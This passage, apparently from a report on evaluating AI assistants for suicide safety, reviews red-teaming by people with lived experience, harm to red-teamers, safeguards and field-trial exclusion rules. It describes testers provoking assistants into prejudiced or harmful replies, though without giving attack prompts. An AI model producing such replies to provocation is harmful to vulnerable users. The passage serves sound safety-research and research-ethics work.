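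Public posts by people with suicidal thoughts are another source of test material. A researcher can paste a forum post into an assistant and have clinicians rate the reply. Because anyone can read the post, American rules generally don't treat it as private information, and the researcher may not need consent. The author may see this differently, because they wrote for people with similar experiences rather than for a software company. If a researcher quotes the post word for word, someone may be able to find its author with a search engine. Rewording the post, as the therapists did with prepared statements in the study by Judd and colleagues, reduces this risk, but it can remove the slang and half-finished sentences that made the original useful.

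A forum post is also a poor substitute for a conversation. People often explain their whole situation in a post, while a chatbot user may begin with a few words and reveal more only if the first reply goes well. Clinicians can judge whether the assistant's reply to a post was kind, accurate and safe, but the person who posted never sees that reply, so their later posts can't show whether it would have helped.

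## Red-teaming by people with lived experience

Developers can ask people with lived experience, meaning first-hand experience of the harm under study, to judge an assistant's replies or to red-team it. Someone who has been through a suicidal crisis, for example, can tell developers how a reply would have affected them, which developers can't learn from a forum post. People with lived experience may also notice failures that engineers, clinicians and simulated attackers miss. But the work may hurt them more, because they have to draw on memories of the harm.

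### What first-hand experience adds

Red-teamers can only test for failures they think of. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) argues that current red-teaming favours risks that are easy to measure, matter for regulatory compliance or have caused public controversy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) draws a parallel with the early years of social media, when companies relied on their own engineers to recognise harmful content and often underestimated the harms that women and minorities faced.

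Red-teamers test how assistants treat people in distress. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's testers have posed as a bereaved user, a user seeking mental health advice and a user who intends self-harm. But a tester who has never been suicidal has to guess what a suicidal person would write and which replies would make matters worse.

Some of those guesses are probably wrong. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein et al., 2026) surveyed 202 adults who had recently had mental health problems and had turned to AI for emotional support. Most were already in clinical care, and their most common reason for using AI was that they did not want to burden other people. An assistant that tells such a person to call a friend may satisfy a scoring guide without addressing that worry. Varadarajan and colleagues point out that safety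 tests may assume that users know they are in crisis, want clinical help and can act on a referral.

Participants in the survey also ranked honesty above warmth, and the more acute their problems were, the less they wanted an assistant to escalate a crisis. Escalation may still be right, since someone close to a suicide attempt may not want the call that would prevent it. People with lived experience can explain why a reply would have failed them, but that doesn't settle how an assistant should behave.

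Some evidence suggests that members of a targeted group judge a model's replies differently from outsiders. In *STAR*, a Google DeepMind study (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), 225 people held 8,360 conversations in which they tried to make a language model break content rules. When an attack involved hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group, the researchers had members of that group rate most of the conversations and had outsiders rate some for comparison. Members of the targeted group gave harsher ratings. A harsher rating isn't automatically more accurate, but people who have heard an insult all their lives are more likely to recognise it when it is phrased politely.

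Whether this applies to suicide is less clear. Someone who survived an attempt last year, someone who had suicidal thoughts as a teenager and a parent who lost a child to suicide may all read the same reply differently, so a developer who recruits only one of them learns about only one kind of experience.

### The KAIST study

The closest evidence on how this work affects people comes from KAIST, a South Korean university, and concerns prejudice rather than suicide. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside the Seoul area. Many South Koreans look down on these universities, and graduates can face this stigma in job interviews and even dating.

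After 20 minutes of training, each participant had 45 minutes to try to make an assistant, usually ChatGPT, produce prejudiced replies about people like them. They could adapt general templates or invent their own approaches, and they rated how harmful each reply was. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful.

Many participants built their attacks on discrimination they had experienced, witnessed or feared. They also objected to replies that an outsider might have judged harmless. They consistently rated replies as harmful when those replies treated discrimination as a fact of life and advised the user to overcome it by personal effort. One participant said that hearing the same safe answer repeatedly felt hypocritical, and a suicidal user might well feel the same about a stock crisis message. But no outsiders attempted the same task, so the study can't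 show that insiders find more failures.

Participants filled in psychological questionnaires immediately before and after the task.

| Measure | Change | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Distress, rated from 0 to 100 | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 |
| Expecting others to judge them by the stereotype | Rose | 0.71 |
| Esteem for their group, including how they think others see it | Fell | 0.47 |
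| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | 0.27 |
| Positive emotions | No significant change | 0.08 |

The effect size *d* is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. (The last two values follow from the published test statistics.) If the changes followed a bell curve, a *d* of 1.08 would mean that about 86% of participants, or 17 of the 20, felt more distressed afterwards. But *d* doesn't show how many points their distress rose, because a small rise shared by nearly everyone also produces a large *d*.

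Kim and colleagues suggest that participants may have protected their self-esteem by seeing the work as a contribution to their community. That is possible, but self-esteem did fall slightly, and a study of 20 people could easily miss a moderate fall. It therefore remains uncertain whether the work harmed participants' self-esteem.

The study also had no control group. Participants rated their effort at 8.4 out of 10, so some of the negative emotion may have come from 45 minutes of demanding work. A comparison group that attacked the assistant using stereotypes about a group they didn't belong to would have helped separate the effect of the task from the effect of seeing one's own group insulted. The researchers did not follow up with participants, so the distress may have passed within the hour or lasted for weeks.

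Five participants had reactions that worried the researchers enough to recommend follow-up support. One had a pounding heart and began to accept the prejudiced replies instead of contesting them. Others felt ashamed or drained, or feared their future might not turn out well. The replies were dangerous partly because participants took them for public opinion. One said "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me" because the model had learned from what people write.

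Yet 14 of the 20 participants said 45 minutes was too short, and most were willing to take part again. Participants described feeling proud of a successful attack and hurt by what it had produced, sometimes in the same sentence. One was angry at having succeeded "too well". When the assistant refused to insult them, some felt comforted as well as disappointed, but one felt ashamed of having repeatedly presented himself as inferior to get a reaction. A red-teamer's wish to continue is therefore weak evidence that continuing is safe for them.

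### The safeguards and the evidence for them

Kim and colleagues developed their safety procedures with a counselling psychologist. The recruitment notice warned applicants that they might see offensive content about their education. Applicants then completed a questionnaire on trauma symptoms. The researchers excluded seven people who reported any sign of hyperarousal, such as disturbed sleep or constant alertness, and gave them information about counselling. At the start of each session, a researcher explained the consent form aloud and continued only if the participant agreed again. Participants could stop at any time and still receive full payment.

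During the task, researchers with training in counselling psychology watched participants over a video link for signs of distress and could end the session. After the task, participants had at least five minutes to rest, with a guided breathing exercise if they wanted it. After an interview, the researchers explained the purpose of the study and told participants that discomfort was a natural response. The researchers also gave participants contact details for free counselling, which they could ask for during the following week.

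The study doesn't show that any of these safeguards reduced harm, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate or compare them. Some had visible results. Screening kept seven people out, one participant used the right to stop and finished ten minutes early, and the researchers noticed five people who needed further support. The risk notice, repeated consent, time to rest and debriefing had no such visible results, although all are sensible and inexpensive.

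The effects of the rest break and the debriefing are especially hard to judge because participants last rated their distress before either one. A third rating at the end of the session would have shown whether they logged off calmer than they were after the task. To find out which safeguard helped, researchers would have to vary them, for example by randomly assigning some participants a longer break.

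No participant reported lasting distress, but this is weak evidence that the offer of counselling was enough. Gillespie and colleagues criticise organisers who call a red-teaming event safe because nobody used the on-call therapists. People may avoid the therapists out of embarrassment or because they don't realise they need help.

The KAIST results describe only people without the listed trauma symptoms, so an unscreened group might have reacted worse. The screening creates a more serious problem for tests about suicide. A developer studying prejudice against universities can exclude people with these symptoms and still find plenty of testers. But poor sleep and constant alertness are common among people who have been suicidal, so the same rule could exclude many of the people whose experience the developer needs. A better rule might consider how someone is doing now and which task they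 would perform, since reading a scoring guide is much less demanding than provoking an assistant.

### Harm to professional red-teamers

People who red-team for a living do it for far longer than 45 minutes. In mid-2023, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (*AURA*, 2024) surveyed 67 people who moderated, labelled or red-teamed harmful content, and interviewed 22. Seven of the interviewees and nine of the survey respondents did red-teaming, and eight of those nine respondents had worked with self-harm content.

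Workers described poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness to danger. One survey respondent called content work "scarring [their] brain for money". Workers also described moral injury, the guilt or shame people feel after acting against their own values. Being good at making a model produce harmful output could make red-teamers feel worse about themselves.

The survey found less distress on average than the interviews did. Respondents rated their sleep between fair and good, and nightmares or intrusive thoughts were rare. But most of the 67 workers surveyed did no red-teaming, and the sample probably missed people who had left because the work distressed them. Workers with longer unbroken spells of exposure tended to sleep worse (correlation 0.43). This is a reason to keep sessions short, though it doesn't prove that long ones cause bad sleep. Red-teamers typically worked with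 such content for an hour and a half at a stretch.

In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) explain that red-teaming may have effects that content moderation does not, because a red-teamer takes on a role and helps to create the material instead of reviewing what someone else has made. Knowing that the other party is a machine may not fully protect the red-teamer. In one experiment they cite, people who gave electric shocks to a virtual learner showed physical signs of stress even when the learner communicated only by text.

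Pendse and colleagues propose remedies from other professions. Actors use "de-roling", a set of exercises for separating themselves from a character, and talk with colleagues about how a part affected them. Social workers benefit from a varied caseload. Photographers and journalists who handle images of war learn to recognize their own early signs of stress, and some use small rituals to mark the start and end of a session. Red-teamers could try all of these, but the evidence comes from those other professions, and Pendse and colleagues did not test whether the remedies help red-teamers.

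De-roling also seems least suited to red-teamers with lived experience. Someone who has written messages from memories of their own crisis has no separate character to put aside, as an actor playing a suicidal patient does. Talking with others who have done the same work may help them more, as long as confidentiality agreements allow it.

One red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues that working from a prepared list of prompts helped, because they could reassure themselves that "I didn't come up with this". This suggests that inventing an attack may be a burden separate from reading the result. But using someone else's list removes much of the reason for recruiting a person with lived experience.

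The same interviewee wanted people of many backgrounds on a red team and warned that repeatedly seeing offensive material about oneself can have lasting effects. If a company assigns every test about suicide to its only employee with a history of suicide attempts, the burden falls on that one person.

### Lessons from suicide research

Suicide researchers have involved people with lived experience as advisers, co-researchers and research subjects for longer than AI developers have. They have learned a lot about what goes wrong in these partnerships, but much less about how to keep people safe.

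*Lived Experience Participation in Suicide Prevention Activities in Australia, a Scoping Review* (Purdon, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) examined 42 publications from 2016 to 2023. Twenty reported no safety measures, and only nine reported any effect on the people with lived experience. Some of the researchers may have had good procedures but not described them. Either way, developers who want to copy what works will find little guidance in these publications.

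Studies that excluded people after a recent crisis used different rules, and researchers rarely explained their choice. Some required only that participants not be currently at risk, while another required a year without a suicide attempt or serious thoughts of one. Studies without such limits were no more likely to report bad outcomes, but so few studies reported outcomes at all that this is weak evidence about whether the limits are necessary.

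"Lived experience" is also a vague term. Only 12 of the 42 publications defined it, and Purdon and colleagues noticed an apparent preference for bereaved people and carers over people who had been suicidal themselves. Bereaved relatives can tell a developer much about warning signs and what families never saw, but they can't say from experience how a chatbot's reply reads to someone who wants to die. A developer who reports consulting people with lived experience should therefore say whose experience it was.

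Krysinska, Ozols and colleagues (2025), in *‘Wisdom Is Knowledge Plus Experience’*, interviewed 19 people with lived experience of suicide and 17 suicide researchers, ten of whom also disclosed such experience. The interviewees described emotional strain, the risk that a study's language or procedures might revive a trauma, and how a person's readiness to contribute changes over time. Someone who was well when they agreed to red-team in March may not be well in June, so one screening at recruitment is not enough for work that lasts months. Checking again before each session would be better, and people should be able to skip a session without giving a reason.

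The best-documented example of safety measures comes from #chatsafe, an Australian program that teaches young people to communicate safely about suicide online. *The #chatsafe Youth Participation Model* (La Sala, Carrotte et al., 2026) evaluates nine workshops in which 107 people aged 15 to 25 designed social media content. About two-thirds had had suicidal thoughts at some time, and a quarter had attempted suicide. Participants wrote down beforehand how they usually coped with distress, and a staff member used these plans to look out for them on the day. They also had a quiet room, and a psychologist was on call.

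Nobody needed the psychologist, and the researchers recorded no adverse events. But of the 87 people who answered a survey sent a day or two later, about 6% said the workshop had upset them, and two said it had made them feel suicidal or want to harm themselves. La Sala and colleagues suspect that these two chose the same answer for every item, because their other ratings were favourable. That may be right, but the KAIST participants show that people can value an activity that hurts them. The survey showed both people helpline numbers, and staff would have called them only if they had asked to withdraw. A developer who asks about suicidal feelings or self-harm should be ready to follow up with everyone who reports them.

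Even so, these results are encouraging for a six-hour workshop on suicide with young people, many of whom had been suicidal. They are less informative about red-teaming, because the participants were trying to create helpful material. Neither these results nor the reassuring evidence on asking people about suicide shows how people are affected by spending an afternoon trying to get an AI system to say cruel things.

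### Matching the role to the exposure

A developer can learn from people with lived experience without asking anyone to provoke an assistant. The table ranks five roles by how directly each exposes a person to harmful replies.

| Role | What the person encounters | What they can contribute | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising on a scoring guide | Rules and short examples | A view of what should count as a failure | The developer may ignore the advice |
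| Writing test cases | Their own memories, but no replies | Realistic messages, including hints that outsiders would miss | They can't respond to an unexpected reply |
| Judging finished transcripts | Harmful replies addressed to someone else | Recognition of subtle harm | They can't explore a weakness further |
| Trying an assistant in prepared scenarios | Replies addressed to them, mostly without provocation | Their reactions as a user | The scenarios limit what they find |
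| Provoking the assistant | Harmful replies that they worked to produce | Follow-up questions drawn from experience | Probably the greatest risk of distress |

The order is a judgement, because none of these studies compared distress across the roles. For some people, writing about the worst night of their life would be harder than reading a stranger's transcript. Developers should describe the tasks in detail and let people choose.

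Clinicians already do several of these jobs. Twelve clinicians helped design *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to adolescents. The team chose seven of them after a paid trial in which they drafted scenarios and reviewed one another's. A paid trial would suit people with lived experience too, because they could find out what the work is like before committing to it. They could also use a structured form to judge finished conversations, as clinicians did for Bentley and colleagues.

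In *AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, Yoo and Rodriguez (2025) built a chatbot on GPT-4o and interviewed 17 people with lived experience of depression as they tried it in prepared scenarios about managing the condition. The participants cared about privacy and personalisation as well as information, emotional support and crisis management. A developer can learn what users care about in this way without asking anyone to make the chatbot fail.

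Scripts can also limit exposure during live tests. The therapists who reworded prepared statements for Judd and colleagues had instructions not to adapt their messages to the chatbot's replies. This keeps testers at a distance and makes conversations easier to compare, but it also means nobody follows up on a reply that seems slightly wrong.

The strongest argument for direct provocation is that people with lived experience know how to follow up on an assistant's replies. Attacks in the KAIST study lasted nearly seven exchanges on average, and one participant said his follow-up questions came to mind because of his own understanding of the situation. An assistant's gradual shift toward agreeing with a hopeless user may only appear in a conversation like that. A developer could preserve some of this skill by having a colleague run the conversation while the person with lived experience reads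 a summary of the replies and suggests what to write next. A small trial could test whether a summary keeps enough of the detail.

Assigning attacking and judging to different people doesn't by itself reduce anyone's exposure to harmful material. Weidinger and colleagues separated the two jobs, and no participant saw the same conversation twice, but at least 198 of the 313 participants did both jobs at some point. A developer who separates the roles to protect people should also limit the total time each person spends with harmful material.

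For tests about suicide, it makes sense to start with scoring guides, test cases and selected transcripts, and to use simulated attackers for most of the provocation. People with lived experience should provoke an assistant directly only when the other methods leave an important question open. They should also want to do it and be well at the time, and someone who can stop the session should be watching.

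### Pay, authority and tokenism

KAIST participants received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or roughly $15 to $19 an hour. The #chatsafe workshops paid 30 Australian dollars an hour, and 93% of the participants who answered the survey considered this fair. By contrast, Gillespie and colleagues report that AI companies have compensated outside experts with prestige, job opportunities or free use of a model instead of money.

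How people are paid matters as well as how much. A bonus for each successful attack would reward a distressed person for carrying on. Weidinger and colleagues paid participants for their time, at local living-wage rates, so nobody had a reason to rush, and Kim's team promised full payment to anyone who stopped. High pay might tempt someone in financial trouble to accept work that is bad for them, but low pay is a poor solution because they would face the same risk for less money. A developer that pays clinicians to write test cases should pay people with lived experience the same rate for the same task.

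Payment doesn't give people influence over the results. Researchers often describe participation as a ladder that runs from no involvement, through token consultation, to full control by the people affected. In a real partnership, which sits near the top, participants share decisions from planning onwards. Many of those who spoke to Krysinska and colleagues mentioned the risk of token involvement. One had joined an expert group with seven professors and said, "I'm afraid to open my mouth on that committee."

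The #chatsafe workshops fall in between. Participants' ideas shaped two national campaigns, and a few people returned to develop theirs further, but staff decided on the final content. Expert review is reasonable for a subject as dangerous as suicide. Still, one participant objected to "doing one workshop and never hearing about the project again", which would have taken little effort to prevent.

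In red-teaming, the most important decision is what counts as a failure. If people with lived experience find a reply cruel and the scoring guide has no category for cruelty, their finding isn't recorded. It can also be lost in a majority vote. Weidinger and colleagues avoided this by asking raters to explain their judgements. When two raters differed widely, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating, and the researchers kept all three. When the subject was an attack on a particular group, the third person belonged to that group too.

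People with lived experience shouldn't automatically make the final decision. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, participants with the most acute problems were the least keen on crisis escalation, and a developer who simply followed their preference might remove a safeguard that saves lives. Clinicians also overlook things, such as when they recommend services that people have already tried and found useless. A fair arrangement would give both groups a vote on the scoring guide before testing starts and publish any remaining disagreements.

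Influence also depends on what happens after the test. Gillespie and colleagues note that nobody outside the companies knows how many of the problems red-teamers find get fixed, and confidentiality agreements can prevent red-teamers from asking in public. A developer could commit in advance to telling participants which failures it fixed, which it did not, and why. It could also let them speak freely about how the work affected them, even if the details of an attack must stay secret.

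Acting on participants' findings also matters for their safety. Several KAIST participants said they tolerated the hurt because they believed their work would make AI better for others like them. Kim and colleagues recorded this in interviews but did not test whether the belief protected anyone. The researchers worked at universities, and the companies that made the assistants were free to ignore the findings. If a sense of purpose helps people bear the work, a developer who collects their findings and changes nothing takes away that protection after they have already been distressed.

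## Deciding who may enter a field trial

Once simulated tests and red-teaming have exposed an assistant's worst failures, researchers can plan a field trial. Before it opens, they write inclusion criteria, which every participant must meet, and exclusion criteria, any one of which keeps an applicant out. For suicide risk, they usually take a question from a screening scale, set a cut-off and turn away everyone who scores above it. That cut-off can determine whether the trial includes any at-risk participants.

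### What one point on a scale can do

*Falling between the cracks* (Godinho, Schell and Cunningham, 2021) describes a trial of an online depression program in which the researchers changed the cut-off on item 9 of the PHQ-9, which covers thoughts of death or self-harm, partway through recruiting. In one period they excluded anyone who scored above 0, and in another only people who scored above 1, which let in applicants who had had such thoughts on "several days" in the past two weeks. Twice as many participants entered under the looser rule, although the other criteria and the recruitment methods stayed the same. If about as many people applied in each period, roughly half of those who entered under the looser rule had scored exactly 1.

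The period a screening question covers also matters. In *The Prevalence and Incidence of Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior*, Jaroszewski, Bailen and colleagues (2025) studied 80 adults in a trial of a treatment app. A clinician asked each of them about past and recent suicidal thoughts at the start of the trial, so we can work out how many people a stricter entry rule would have excluded.

| If the trial had also excluded anyone with... | People removed | People left |
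|---|---|---|
| A past suicide attempt | 8 (10%) | 72 |
| A wish to be dead in the past month | 20 (25%) | 60 |
| Active suicidal thoughts at any time in their life | 33 (41%) | 47 |
| A wish to be dead at any time in their life | 52 (65%) | 28 |

A researcher could describe any of these rules as "excluding people at risk of suicide", and a reader could not tell whether the trial had excluded a tenth of its potential participants or two-thirds.

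### How many trials exclude people at risk

Most trials of digital treatments have some rule of this kind. Jaroszewski and colleagues cite two reviews of depression and anxiety trials, from 2016 and 2022, in which between 60% and 90% of trials excluded people for suicide risk. The 2016 review gives a breakdown:

| Reason for exclusion | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts, plans or intent at the time of screening | 33% |
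| Suicidal thoughts in the recent past, such as the last two weeks | 70% |
| A history of suicidality, such as an earlier attempt | Nearly 15% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some trials had more than one rule. These trials mostly tested online courses and predate today's AI assistants, so the figures describe the practices AI researchers inherited rather than what they do now.

Sander, Gerhardinger and colleagues (2020), in *Suicide risk management in research on internet-based interventions for depression*, found that a similar share of trials, 17 of 24 (71%), excluded people at risk. Three of those 17 didn't specify what level of risk they meant, and the rest used different cutoffs. One trial excluded people who scored above 1 on the PHQ-9 item and another only those who scored above 2, so someone who thought about death on more than half the days could have joined the second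 trial but not the first. Bailey and colleagues found that trials of programs designed for suicidal people are much more open, presumably because excluding people at risk would leave no one to study.

Researchers exclude people at risk partly because of ethics committees. Nine of the 13 researchers who answered Sander and colleagues' questionnaire had excluded people at risk, and all nine said their ethics committee had influenced them. Three added the exclusion after a committee rejected their first application. Others added it before applying because they expected a refusal.

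### The case for exclusion

The best reason to exclude people at risk is that researchers may be unable to help them. In an online trial, a participant may be hundreds of miles away, and a researcher may read a worrying message hours after it arrives. Researchers can easily be unprepared for this. Midway through *A Randomized Feasibility/Acceptability Trial of Acceptance and Commitment Therapy*, a study of people with HIV who drank at unhealthy levels, a participant reported suicidal thoughts and needed a welfare check. The ethics board then required participants to give a physical address where emergency services could reach them. Six of the researchers who spoke to Sander and colleagues doubted that internet programs could offer enough help in a crisis.

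The product may also do harm, even if it is based on sound ideas. Simon, Shortreed and colleagues randomised 18,882 American outpatients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts (*Effect of offering care management or online dialectical behavior therapy skills training*). Some were offered online training in skills from dialectical behavior therapy, an established treatment for people who harm themselves. Others were offered care management, in which staff contacted patients and helped them follow up on treatment, and the rest continued their usual care. Patients offered the skills training had a significantly higher risk of self-harm than those in usual care, according to the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022). Care management made no difference to that risk.

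This happened even though the patients belonged to health systems that could treat them. The trial's protocol, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, added both programs to ordinary care and left patients free to use any other service. If a respectable therapy can do this when delivered online in a brief form, a developer can't assume that an untested assistant is harmless just because its advice sounds reasonable.

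### The case for inclusion

The same trial is also the best argument for including people at risk. If Simon and colleagues had studied healthy volunteers, they could not have found that the skills training increased self-harm among suicidal patients, and health systems might have offered it widely. Excluding people at risk protects the few hundred who would have joined a trial, but many more will then use the product without anyone knowing how it affects them.

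Exclusion can also be unfair. People with suicidal thoughts need good digital treatment at least as much as other patients do, and some would never see a therapist in person. Four of the researchers in Sander and colleagues' study considered it unethical to exclude such people from programs that might help. People who are turned away may still use the product. *Optimizing internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy for alcohol misuse* describes a Canadian trial that excluded people for suicide risk, among other reasons. The researchers planned to refer excluded applicants to other services or offer them the same course outside the trial. The second option may be kind, but anyone who took it would use the course without contributing to the evidence about it.

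A little evidence suggests that people with some suicide risk do about as well as others. In *Remaining between the cracks*, Godinho, Schell and Cunningham followed part of their sample for six months. Participants with some risk had more severe symptoms at the start, but they used the program as much as those with none, and using it had a similar effect on their outcomes. The researchers conclude that people at risk "greatly benefit" from such programs, but a lack of difference between the two groups can't support so strong a claim. Their cut-off also excluded anyone with frequent suicidal thoughts, so the study provides no evidence about those people.

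Finally, no rule can keep suicidal thoughts out of a trial, because applicants can hide them and someone who had none at screening may have them three weeks later. Four of the researchers who excluded people at risk didn't tell applicants about the rule, because they feared that applicants would conceal their thoughts and miss out on help. Four others believed they had a duty to disclose it. Disclosure seems right, but it works better if an honest answer leads to a conversation with a clinician instead of an automatic rejection. Researchers need a plan for participants who become suicidal anyway, and having one weakens the argument for exclusion.

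Excluding people at risk is reasonable when a product is new and nobody could respond in time. It is much harder to defend when the developer can afford clinicians or already sells the product to the public. A developer that excludes people at risk should say so wherever it describes the product as safe.

### How exclusion distorts a harm rate

A simple example with invented numbers shows how misleading such a claim can be. Suppose that 20% of an assistant's users are at risk, that the assistant harms 5% of them over some period, and that it harms 1% of everyone else. A trial that excludes people at risk would report a rate of about 1%. The true rate among all users is:

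(0.20 × 5%) + (0.80 × 1%) = 1.8%

Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users and harms 10 of the 200 who are at risk and 8 of the other 800. A trial that excludes the at-risk users would find a harm rate of 1%, when the overall rate is 1.8%, and it would detect none of the harm in the group where most of it occurs.

Recruiting a cross-section of users would correct the average but might still reveal little about people at risk. A trial with 100 participants would include about 20 at-risk people, and if each had a 5% chance of harm, the chance that none of them came to harm would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The overall rate of 1.8% is also a poor guide for any individual, because it is too high for most users and far too low for those at risk. A better trial would recruit more at-risk participants than their share of users, report their results separately, and weight the two groups to estimate the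 overall rate.

### The body dysmorphic disorder trial

Jaroszewski and colleagues' trial is a useful test of a moderate entry rule. It studied Perspectives, an app for people with body dysmorphic disorder, who are preoccupied with flaws in their appearance that others barely notice. Suicidal thoughts and attempts are common among people with the disorder. The app delivered 12 weeks of cognitive behavioural therapy through exercises and lessons. Coaches with bachelor's degrees phoned participants twice and answered messages. Some participants started immediately, and the others started after three months on a waiting list.

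The researchers accepted people who had previously attempted or planned suicide, as well as people who had recently wished to be dead. They excluded anyone who had had active suicidal thoughts in the past month, was already in therapy, or had very severe depression, a severe substance use disorder, a bipolar disorder or a psychotic disorder. Of 107 people screened, 27 did not enter, but only four of them were turned away for recent active suicidal thoughts. The 80 participants still included 33 who had had active suicidal thoughts at some time and eight who had attempted suicide.

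Each week, participants chose one of four statements about thoughts of death and suicide.

| Most serious answer during the trial | Participants |
|---|---|
| No such thoughts | 46 (57.5%) |
| Life felt empty, or they wondered if it was worth living | 24 (30%) |
| Thoughts of suicide or death several times a week | 10 (12.5%) |
| Detailed daily thoughts, a specific plan or an attempt | 0 |

Jaroszewski and colleagues describe the 34 people in the second and third rows as having thought about death or suicide. That description may not fit everyone in the second row, since someone can find life empty without thinking about death. But 20 participants reported worse thoughts at some point than in the week before the trial, which confirms that screening at entry is not enough.

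Eleven participants triggered 12 alerts, ten for thoughts of death or suicide and two for worsening symptoms. In all but one case, a clinician reached the participant by phone within hours, assessed the danger and made or reviewed a safety plan. The clinicians judged everyone they reached to be at low risk of attempting suicide in the near future. The remaining participant didn't answer calls or emails but kept using the app. The researchers eventually withdrew this person from the trial and emailed them a list of services.

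Nobody reported a suicide attempt, which is encouraging because a stricter rule would have excluded many of these people for no apparent gain in safety. But participants left 397 of 1,440 weekly questionnaires unanswered (27.5%), and people who feel worst may be the least likely to reply, as the German interviews about phone surveys suggested. Clinicians also assessed participants halfway through and at the end, so a missed attempt is less likely among those who stayed. Even with no attempts among 80 people, the true rate could be nearly 4%.

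The researchers also tried to predict who would have suicidal thoughts. Participants who had once attempted suicide had 11 times the odds of reporting thoughts of suicide or death several times in a week, but there were only eight such participants, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 59. The link was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, depression and other factors. An earlier attempt is a good reason to monitor someone more closely, but this trial's results don't support excluding people who have made one.

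The Perspectives results apply less well to AI assistants, because Perspectives taught a prepared course. An assistant tested with the same screening rule and alerts could still give a participant a dangerous reply.

### Rules in studies of AI assistants

Studies of AI assistants have very different rules about who may take part, and some exclude nearly everyone whose reaction would matter most for safety. In *MEM-STRESS*, a four-week study, Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 60 adults from a university community a chatbot for managing stress. Half used a version that could draw on data from a smart ring, such as sleep and heart rate. The study excluded anyone who reported a mental health diagnosis or substantial psychological distress. People under a lot of stress could still join, and 14 of the 60 scored in the high range on a stress questionnaire.

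That rule suited the main question, whether ring data would improve the conversations, but not questions about safety. The chatbot had instructions to stop coaching and point to emergency help if someone mentioned suicide, but a group selected this way would seldom test those instructions. Shimgekar and colleagues recognise the gap and call for tested crisis procedures before anyone uses such a chatbot for more than self-guided support.

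Tulbure, Spătaru and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, tested a chatbot based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet alongside four weekly group counselling sessions. They accepted students who scored up to 1 on the PHQ-9 item about suicidal ideation, so a student who had thought about death or self-harm on several days could take part, although their summary states that they excluded students with suicidal ideation. The stricter of Godinho and colleagues' two rules would have excluded the same student as a suicide risk. Tulbure and colleagues also excluded students with a current disorder, psychiatric medication or other counselling. Of 72 students screened, 37 were eligible and 19 started. There were no adverse events, which is unsurprising in such a small and healthy group.

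*Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes a much bolder claim about Ash, a mental health assistant. The researchers reviewed 1,808 user records and analysed 305. Users needed at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety to be included, but the researchers excluded anyone who answered yes to questions 3 to 6 of the C-SSRS, which cover suicide methods, intent, plans and attempts. They also required at least one follow-up questionnaire, which removed anyone who had a bad experience and left before completing one.

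Ash was available in app stores at the time, so excluding people from the analysis didn't necessarily keep them from using it. Hull and colleagues checked a random sample of 1,200 sessions for missed signs of crisis and found none. This is good evidence that the detection software worked for the users they selected, but it can't justify the word "safe" in the title. Some of the researchers work for Ash's maker, which has an obvious interest in having the product called safe.

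Exclusion rules can also apply after people have joined a trial. *Effectiveness of the Wellness Together Canada Portal* (Basnet and Chaiton, 2024) is a protocol for testing a government-funded website with 2,000 adults. The website offers self-help tools, counselling and crisis support, and two million people visited it in about a year. The protocol excludes people at risk of suicide and withdraws any participant who has suicidal thoughts at any of six later assessments. The website is not an AI assistant, but a developer of one could easily copy this trial design.

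Withdrawing participants who become suicidal would hide the outcome that matters most. If the portal made some people suicidal, they would leave the trial and nobody would learn whether they recovered. They would also lose money by answering honestly, because participants earn two Canadian dollars for each fortnightly questionnaire. According to the protocol, the researchers expect no adverse events because the study carries no more than minimal risk. The follow-up questionnaires listed in the protocol don't ask about suicidal thoughts, so it is unclear how the researchers would notice them. Applicants who fail the first screening see a page that says they are not eligible and thanks them for their time. The protocol doesn't mention directing them to help, although they have just disclosed a risk of suicide.

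Taking a participant off an AI assistant and removing them from the study are separate decisions. If the assistant seems to be making a participant worse, researchers should suspend that person's access, help them find care and, with their agreement, keep asking how they are.

Chatbot trials can be more open than this: Glasner and colleagues' trial of Sona included people who screened positive on the PHQ-9 item.

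### Graded entry

Researchers can begin with people who were once in danger but no longer are, then widen eligibility as they learn how the assistant behaves. This avoids both excluding everyone at risk and admitting everyone at once.

Trials of online self-help for suicidal thoughts have also widened their entry rules. An early Dutch trial, *The effectiveness of a web-based self-help intervention to reduce suicidal thoughts*, admitted people with mild to moderate suicidal thoughts but excluded those with severe thoughts or severe depression. *Effectiveness of a Web-Based Self-Help Program for Suicidal Thinking*, a later Australian trial, dropped both limits and excluded people only for a suicide attempt in the past month, a history of psychotic disorder, or practical reasons such as living abroad. More recently, *Adherence and efficacy outcomes in young Australians with suicidal ideation*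 tested an app with people aged 17 to 24 and required them to have had suicidal thoughts in the past 30 days.

A field trial of an AI assistant requires more caution than a trial of these prepared programs. The following steps are one way to proceed, and each keeps the protections of the previous step.

| Step | Who may enter | What researchers need first |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Past risk | People who once had active suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide, but have had no suicidal thoughts in the past month and no attempt in the past three months | Good results in simulated tests, a phone number and address for each participant, a personal crisis plan, and a clinician who can call within a day |
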